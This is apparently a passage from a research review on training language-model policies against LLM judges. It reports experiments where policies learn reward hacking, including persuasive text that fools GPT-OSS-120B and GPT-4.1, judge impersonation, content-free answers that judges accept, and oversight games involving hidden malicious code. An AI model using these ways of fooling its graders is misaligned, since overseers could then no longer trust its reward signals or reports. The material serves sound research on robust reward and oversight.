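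They then trained policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The reward was the judge's expected score, which avoids many of the ties that whole-number scores produce. For example, an answer received 7.4 if the judge gave a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8. At intervals, GPT-OSS-120B scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

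### Agreement did not order the outcomes

The table lists the judges from highest to lowest agreement. "Distilled" judges learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, and "GRPO only" judges learned to reason without seeing it.

| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Trained policies, as scored by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Very high scores |
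| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | In between |
| 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 4B, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |

Training against the judge that agreed most with the stronger judge led to reward hacking, while training against a much smaller judge, whose agreement was 3.8 points lower, produced some of the highest-scoring policies. Three judges with agreement within 0.1 points of each other led to three different outcomes. No cut-off on agreement would have separated the judges that led to high scores from the rest.

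With 738 examples, the margin of error on an alpha near 86 is roughly two points if the scores are close to normally distributed. The test therefore can't distinguish 85.1 from 85.9, but sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap between 85.9 and 89.7.

Agreement with the stronger judge predicted policy quality better among judges built in the same way. The three distilled 8B judges differed mainly in how much they wrote before scoring, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Those that wrote more agreed more with the stronger judge and trained better-scoring policies. This fits Gao and colleagues' suspicion that equally accurate proxies withstand optimization equally well, if it applies only to proxies of one kind. But even among distilled judges, the 8B judge at medium effort agreed with the stronger judge as much as the 4B judge at high effort did, and it trained worse policies.

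The sample is one likely reason agreement predicted so little. To make the judges general, Liu and colleagues took the answers in all 738 examples from a pool of other models, rather than from the policies in training. The test therefore could not measure how a judge would evaluate the answers those policies later learned to write.

Another possible reason is that alpha mixes answers to different prompts, but an experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also trained 8B judges to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, which is closer to the comparison GRPO makes. The reasoning version agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 94.8% of pairs. The non-reasoning version agreed on 90.0%, but a policy trained against it still learned to exploit it.

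Two common remedies also failed to prevent reward hacking with the 14B non-reasoning judge. The first was to give the judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B, which raised its agreement by 1.9 points. The second was a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of the penalty, and none prevented the hacking.

### Does reasoning make a judge a better source of reward?

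Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the stronger judge's reasoning during its own training. Results from the GRPO-only judges support this, since those judges reasoned before scoring and still led to reward hacking. But distillation is not sufficient, because policies trained against a distilled 1.7B judge also got worse as training went on, though less than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart.

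Distillation may help because a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone whose presentation went badly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A test would count this as agreement, but training against this judge would teach a policy to write bullet points.

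Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, picked the better answer about equally often (74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark). An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when it was trained against Qwen3-14B, but its quality collapsed when it was trained against RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro checked the judges' stated reasons against reference explanations. On the same benchmark, the reasons given for correct verdicts failed this check 40.0% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B.

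Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues used in training, accuracy on verdicts correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reason also passed, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. For the six judges built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.81 to 0.92 for verdicts with sound reasons. Agreement on verdicts therefore predicted policy quality fairly well among closely related judges but poorly once a different kind of judge was included, much as in Liu and colleagues' results.

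GPT-OSS-120B's reasons failed the check on 37.9% of its correct verdicts, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference explanations and did the checking, so some valid reasons may have failed because they differed from those explanations. Still, a small judge that learns GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may learn some bad reasons too.

#### Evidence against reasoning judges

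Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that non-reasoning judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges. They fine-tuned Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to match a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of stories. They then trained creative-writing policies with online direct preference optimization, in which the judge picks the better of two new answers and the update raises that answer's probability relative to the other's.

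The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. Within a single training run for a reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% agreement also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

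The difference in training methods may explain why this result differs from Liu and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO and no distillation, and Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also did badly when trained this way. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge wrote no reasoning, so there was none to distil. It may also have favoured the non-reasoning judges, which shared its format and model family. When another Qwen3 model compared some of the policies' answers, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

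Evidence from a different task is also mixed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used judges to detect cheating on programming problems and penalized the policy when a judge flagged an answer. Four judges started with similar accuracy, but the more capable ones generally lost less of it during training. Reasoning improved the final accuracy of Qwen3 235B but lowered that of GLM 5.1.

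They also simulated judges that made errors at random. Simulated judges with 90% or even 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real judges of equal or higher accuracy. This supports the view that the kind of disagreement matters more than the amount.

### When the stronger judge fails too

GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies trained against the distilled 4B and 8B judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the Llama policy's answers to find out why. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that persuaded a judge to give it a high score.

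GPT-OSS-120B was already instructed to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues revised the instructions several times to target this specific behaviour, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

The answers also scored well with GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The table gives the scores in percent, corrected for style.

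| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The policy trained against the pairwise judge learned its own way of deceiving judges. It nearly matched o3, one of the strongest models of 2025, and far outscored a Llama model almost nine times its size. Without the style correction, it scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

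On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1's instructions require it to write its own answer before judging. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) similarly recommends that a judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. The step did not protect GPT-4.1 here, but it was a weak version of the recommendation, because the judge already had both candidates' answers in its prompt when it wrote its own.

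#### What this does to the argument from agreement

The argument's first premise, that the stronger judge is an acceptable reward, was false in this experiment because GPT-OSS-120B gave high scores to answers that were useless to the people asking.

Closer agreement with the stronger judge can make the problem harder to notice. When a policy exploited a non-reasoning judge, its score from GPT-OSS-120B fell, so a team watching that score could have gone back to an earlier version. With the distilled 4B and 8B judges, the score from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, and a team that chose its final policy by that score alone would have chosen a deceptive one.

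It is not clear how the policies found answers that deceived a judge they had never trained against. The small judges may have inherited the weakness from GPT-OSS-120B through distillation, or many language models may share it. GPT-4.1's failure suggests that many models share it, although OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Wong and colleagues found further evidence that such weaknesses carry over from one judge to another. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same policies. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* attributes shared blind spots to judging without a reference answer, and concludes that a larger judge or a more varied set of judges does not restore trustworthy supervision.

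GPT-OSS-120B rejected the answers that exploited the non-reasoning judges, so not every weakness carries over from one judge to another. The distilled judges may have rejected those cruder answers too, which would have left the policy to find a method that worked on both the distilled judges and GPT-OSS-120B.

An evaluation that relies only on the stronger judge can't rule out this kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues also graded their policies with GPT-OSS-120B alone. Nothing suggests that their much smaller policies had learned to deceive it, but the scores can't show that they hadn't. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, the reference judge gave the higher rating to a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line. This wasn't apparent from the rating, but anyone who read a few of the stories would have noticed it.

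Reading the answers takes little effort, and it would have been worth doing when the sudden rise appeared after 700 steps. Tasks with an answer key provide another check, because persuasive writing doesn't change whether the final answer is correct. A judge from a different developer might also have caught the deception, but Liu and colleagues report results only from GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI.

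### What a reasoning judge costs

A reasoning judge must generate reasoning for every rollout, so it can use as much compute as the policy. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each for the policy and another four for the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge.

Training the reasoning judge also takes compute. Based on the reported times, distillation took about 160 to 240 GPU-hours and GRPO another 640 to 1,280, not counting the compute GPT-OSS-120B used to score the training examples. A non-reasoning judge took about 80 to 160 GPU-hours to train.

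The small judge may not be much cheaper to run than the one it imitates, GPT-OSS-120B. That model is a mixture of experts and uses only about 5 billion of its parameters per token, while an 8B Qwen3 judge uses all 8 billion. The larger model needs more memory, but a team should measure the saving before accepting a weaker judge.

Pairwise judging takes much more compute than scoring each answer separately. The reward for an answer is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats, so an answer that beats five of the other seven receives 5/7, or 0.71. Scoring eight answers separately takes eight judge calls, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware. At that rate, 1,200 steps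 would take 30 days, so they did not run larger pairwise experiments.

### How far the results reach

The experiment shows that agreement can fail to predict outcomes, but not how often it does. All the training judges were Qwen3 models that imitated the same stronger judge, and judges from other families may behave differently. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found large differences between same-size judges from different families in school mathematics. The relationship between the policy and the judge may matter too. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that scores on a fixed test strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but that results in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage.

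The policies had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and only the Llama policies reached the very high Arena-Hard scores. Those that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and the same answers might not deceive newer judges, though a stronger policy might find better ways to deceive them.

Liu and colleagues did not train a policy directly against GPT-OSS-120B, so their results don't show how much a team loses by using a small judge instead. Direct training might have exposed the same weakness sooner, or a different one.

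Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking and generally let policies reach a higher peak before their scores fell. A large non-reasoning judge might therefore work well enough in a short run, if the team monitors the policy with something other than the training judge and stops before reward hacking sets in. The policies trained with distilled judges improved slowly before their scores rose sharply, and that early improvement may also have been genuine. The example that Liu and colleagues analyse in detail comes from step 1,100, after the sharp rise had begun.

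## School mathematics: how far judges of similar accuracy are fooled

An answer key can reveal the kind of deception that Liu and colleagues' stronger judge missed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang trained policies on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The judges had no access to the key, but Wang could use it to count the wrong answers they accepted.

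### Counting the wrong answers that a judge accepts

The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief fine-tuning on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. They then trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps on other problems, sampling eight answers per problem, with no KL penalty.

The judge read a problem and a solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes", on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang trained the 0.5B policy against seven of them and the 1.5B policy against five, with two to four runs for each of the 12 combinations.

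To count acceptances, Wang gave each combination a cut-off at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. If *f₀* is the share of wrong answers above this cut-off before training and *f* is the share at some later point, the fooled fraction is

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

*h* is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than it did before training, and 1 if it accepts all of them. For example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers before training and about 86% late in training, so *h* rose to about 0.8.

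The onset is the first step at which *h* reaches a threshold of either 0.3 or 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of *h* over steps 101 to 150.

### More acceptance without more accuracy

Judges accepted a larger share of held-out answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang logged acceptance. The 3B Qwen judge accepted 57% of the 0.5B policy's answers before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Averaged over runs, the largest accuracy gain for any combination at any checkpoint was 3.7 percentage points. That is about one standard error, and it was the best of more than 20 measurements.

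Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment, there was no clear early gain to keep, so stopping early would only have limited the losses.

Accuracy looked better on the training rollouts, where it rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the 1.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, it rose from 51% to 74%. Most of this improvement came from the policy answering less randomly. During training, a policy picks each word at random according to its probabilities, whereas the held-out test always took the most probable word. After 50 steps, this policy had gained 23 points on held-out problems when it sampled at random, but only 3.5 points when it took the most probable word (95% interval −2.4 to 9.4). Training on the true answers produced the same pattern at step 50, so an early rise in rollout accuracy is little evidence that a policy is learning new mathematics from training against a judge.

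#### Training on the true answers

As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, using two runs per policy. On 500 held-out problems, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (1.3 to 9.6) and the 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9).

The 1.5B policy could therefore learn something from this training setup. The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain in 150 steps even with the answer key as its reward, so the control gives no reason to blame the judges for its lack of improvement. The control does suggest that the weaker judges contributed to its drops in accuracy. The 0.5B policy still solved 32% of the problems at step 150 when trained with the answer key, compared with 2% to 11% when trained against the three judges that were least accurate at the start.

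The control also doesn't show that the best judge was worse than the answer key. At step 150, the 1.5B policy solved 61% of 200 problems after training against the 7B Qwen judge and 65% after training on the true answers. Each figure has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Under the 1.5B Qwen judge, accuracy fell to 43%, a clear loss.

### What an accepted error looks like

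In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28. It then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, when the sum is 41. The 7B Qwen judge, the most accurate of the eight, gave this answer a reward of 0.82.

Wang and an AI model read 220 answers that a judge had accepted but the answer key had marked wrong. The first mistake was a wrong plan in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The answers didn't address the judge or use strange formatting to win its approval, and in most combinations they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge rejected.

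Before training, the policies already wrote answers like this, and the judges accepted 16% to 56% of the wrong ones. These flaws were common enough to appear in even a small sample, but the sample could not be used to predict how much more often training would make the policies exploit them.

A judge may miss an error even if it could have solved the problem itself. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts. An answer format that suppressed reasoning kept the policy's accuracy near 20%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%. When the same model worked on its own without that format, it correctly solved about 93% of the problems the policy had got wrong. But when it saw the policy's wrong answers and was told to recompute them, it still accepted 71.9%.

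Making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, because a judge that works independently and accepts only matching answers will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-accept rate can't exceed its own error rate, which is about 7% here. This method works for problems with one short answer, but two good essays or medical explanations needn't match.

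### Judges that start alike and end apart

The next table compares the judges' accuracy before training with what happened during it. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang measured it on answers the policy produced before GRPO training.

| Policy | Judge | AUC before training | Onset (step at which *h* reaches 0.3) | Plateau | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
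|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (33% at start) | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| | Llama 8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| | Llama 3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 1.5B (61% at start) | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |
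| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| | Llama 3B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |

With the 0.5B policy, Llama 8B and Qwen 3B had almost the same AUC and initially accepted similar shares of wrong answers (28% and 27%). A team comparing them on a sample would have had no reason to prefer either for its accuracy. But Llama 8B's plateau was 0.67 and Qwen 3B's was 0.82. The paper gives no interval for this difference, but it does give one for OLMo-2 7B and Llama 8B, whose AUCs were also close. Their plateaus differed by 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.32.

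Across families, a judge's size predicted its plateau no better. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus ranging from 0.37 to 0.85. Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau.

Judges with higher AUC still tended to be fooled less. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and it should be wider because the combinations share judges and policies. For the seven judges of the 0.5B policy, ranking by AUC gives the same order as ranking by plateau, except that three pairs of neighbours swap places. AUC could be used to separate good judges from poor ones, but it was unreliable for choosing between judges with similar scores.

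One possible reason is that this AUC pools answers to different problems, while GRPO compares answers to the same problem. Wang also measured how much of the variation in a judge's scores within a group was unrelated to correctness. In the first eight combinations, this measure had an absolute rank correlation of 0.95 with the plateau, compared with 0.76 for AUC. But it was one of eight candidate measures, and it failed a check that left out the Llama judge.

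#### A blind test of predictors

Wang chose a different candidate, the calibration slope, to test on new judges. The slope describes how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's score. It had also reached 0.95 in the first eight combinations. Wang fixed the prediction formula before training the 0.5B policy against Llama 8B and the two OLMo-2 judges.

AUC ranked the three new judges correctly, while the slope got one of the three pairs wrong. AUC's predictions of the plateau were off by 0.10 on average, and the slope's by 0.19. The test is still inconclusive, because random guessing would rank three judges correctly one time in six. The slope mostly reflects how extreme a judge's scores are, which varies between model families for reasons unrelated to how easily a policy can fool the judge.

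The relationship between AUC and the plateau may not extend to judges fine-tuned for the job. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used judges that saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed sample. The policy trained with the original judge averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks and showed no sign of reward hacking. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge averaged only 55.6% and learned to exploit the judge.

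### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

These results raise the question of whether a judge's resistance to being fooled depends on its own quality or on how far it is ahead of the policy. A stronger judge would help in either case, but if the gap is what matters, a judge that worked well for one policy may fail with a more capable one.

#### Evidence for the gap

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of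 the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or another participant.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The same policy learned to exploit it faster. This result fits the gap explanation and the judge-quality explanation equally well, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the policy's lead over it.

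Their remedy was debate, which uses the policy's own ability to help the judge. The policy also plays a critic that argues the solution is wrong and earns more reward when the judge rejects it. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two rewards. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win almost every debate with long critiques.

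The weakened judge did better when the policy could also reply to the critic. Its accuracy started lower than that of the normal judge with a critic alone but declined about as slowly, and the resulting policy was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge's accuracy declines may matter more than its initial accuracy.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a more formal version of the gap idea. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. Each player gets an Elo rating, as in chess, and the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings. Outside the lowest and highest levels of ability, they model each rating as a straight line in general ability, so the difference is

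E_overseer − E_opponent = c + m₁g₁ − m₂g₂

where *g₁* and *g₂* are the general abilities of the overseer and the opponent, *m₁* and *m₂* are the slopes of the two lines, and *c* is a constant. If the slopes are equal, only the gap *g₁* − *g₂* matters. If *m₂* is zero, only the overseer's ability matters.

The slopes varied widely between games. In a debate game, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, so the judge's own quality decided the outcome. In a game about hiding malicious code, the attacker's rating rose steeply and the overseer's hardly at all. The model therefore allows for both explanations, and the games give no general reason to prefer the one based on the gap. The players were also following prompts, and none had trained against an overseer.

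#### Two comparisons that separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, Wang chose two comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead over its policy was also the weaker judge. One measure of the lead is

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), with logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

| Comparison | Policy and judge | Gap | Steps until *h* reaches 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
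| First | 0.5B policy, Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| | 1.5B policy, Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B policy, Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| | 1.5B policy, Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

With the larger gap, the policy fooled the judge 3.5 times sooner in the first comparison and 1.9 times sooner in the second, and the plateau was higher both times. If the gap determined how soon the policy fooled the judge, the combination with the larger gap should have taken at least as long as the other. Wang had specified both comparisons in advance, but as descriptions rather than formal tests.

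#### Why 12 combinations cannot settle it

For any one policy, the gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so ranking the judges by either gives the same order. Only differences between policies can distinguish the two explanations, and Wang had only two policies. The plateau's correlation was −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference between these correlations reaches zero, as does the corresponding interval for the onset.

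The experiment also barely tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is better than the judge. Only the 0.6B Qwen3 judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, close to the policy's 61%. It took about as long to fool as the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge. Both plateaus were close to 1, so a larger gap between policy and judge could not have raised them much.

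Experiments that vary the policy's size also give mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score after moving about equally far from their starting points. Policy size also made little difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. In Wang's runs, the larger policy brought the 7B Qwen judge to a fooled fraction of 0.5 about twice as fast as the smaller one, but the two showed no clear difference at the 0.3 threshold.

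Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments contain evidence both for and against the gap explanation. With a 4B reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier, as the explanation predicts. The 8B policy's rating peaked at about step 130 and then declined, while the 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. But with non-reasoning judges, larger policies reached higher ratings, and improving the judge helped even when the judge was already as large as the policy. Replacing a 4B judge with a 14B one raised the reference judge's rating of a 4B policy from 1,467 to 1,630, enough to win about 72% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale.

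## Rare errors that a sample misses and training finds

In the school mathematics runs, the judges accepted fluent wrong answers that were common before training, so even a small sample would have contained some. Other flaws stay hidden because the starting policy almost never writes the kind of answer that triggers them. Training can still lead the policy to such answers, and a high agreement figure does little to rule these flaws out.

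### High agreement and empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered such a flaw when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's answers with reference answers. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to stock phrases of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge accepted them.

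The team then tested 12 judges on five sets of questions, using ten answers that make no attempt at the problem. They also measured how well most of these judges agreed with GPT-4o on 2,500 ordinary answers.

| Judge | Kappa with GPT-4o | Content-free answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Master-RM-7B | 0.91 | 0.1% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.89 | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 12.6% |
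| Llama 3 70B | 0.82 | 80.6% |
| General-Verifier | 0.72 | 9.7% |

The three judges with a kappa of about 0.9 accepted between 0.1% and 66.8% of the content-free answers. The 2,500 ordinary answers could hardly reveal this difference, because a model answering normally seldom writes content-free answers. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with GPT-4o more than Qwen2.5-7B did, yet it accepted five times as many of them. GPT-4o itself accepted 14.6%, so it would not have been a safe reward either.

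A small judge doesn't always inherit this flaw from the model it learns from. Multi-sub RM was trained on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts but accepted only 1.1% of the content-free answers. Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM-7B by adding 20,000 opening sentences from worked solutions, labelled as wrong, to the same training data, which brought the rate down to 0.1%.

Changes to the prompt were less reliable. Leaving out the question cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

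### Exposure

A list of answers that fool a judge does not show which of them a policy will learn to write. Huang and colleagues tested their original judge and its fine-tuned version on several kinds of content-free answer. The original judge accepted 24% of one kind and the fine-tuned judge accepted 30%, but the policy learned to exploit only the fine-tuned judge.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit first. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they combined the two rates into a measure called exposure:

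exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2.13% of answers and that the judge wrongly rewards 61% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. At the start of training, the policy therefore receives about three undeserved rewards per step for this pattern.

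The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which solved math problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges, ranging from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, saw the correct answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. Lyu and colleagues tested each judge on 14 kinds of content-free answer, using 471 problems.

Before any intervention, the policy wrote content-free answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the exposure would have been below 0.03. The team therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with content-free ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

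Lyu and colleagues did 36 main GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Four judges were each used on both hard and easy problems, for 24 runs, and the other three on hard problems only, for nine. The remaining three runs were controls with an unseeded policy. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that showed it and were wrong but accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

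### The highest exposure came first

Policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 they exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often came first in only two.

For the 24 runs with the first four judges, Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones. The AUROC in the table is the same statistic as the AUC given for the mathematics judges, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

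| Score, measured before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 0.847 |
| The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

The last row treats less accurate judges as riskier, so a value below 0.5 means that the more accurate judges were slightly riskier in this data. The figure is better evidence that accuracy fails to identify dangerous flaws than that accurate judges are more dangerous, because it rests on only four judges and overall accuracy can't distinguish between the 14 patterns of any one judge. The most accurate of the four, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted almost no content-free answers, and no policy exploited it. Testing a judge directly on known patterns alone gives most of the benefit, since exposure improves on it by only 0.037.

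Huang and colleagues had compared two of the four judges, an original model and a version they had fine-tuned on outputs whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 0.979 against 0.933. Yet policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one, although both judges trained the same starting policies. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the content-free answers on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Here, training for agreement with a stronger judge went along with a worse flaw, the opposite of what happened with Multi-sub RM.

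Seeding all 14 patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal practice. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which the policy wrote one pattern more often but the judge accepted the other at a higher rate. The table shows each pattern's frequency, acceptance rate and exposure in three of these runs.

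| Judge | Exploited first | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.13% × 61%, exposure 3.33 | 0.59% × 90%, exposure 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.58% × 69%, exposure 4.55 | 0.56% × 86%, exposure 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.40% × 90%, exposure 3.23 | 1.87% × 30%, exposure 1.43 |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all six runs. It also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, exploitation began at a step nearly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted curve gives about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4.

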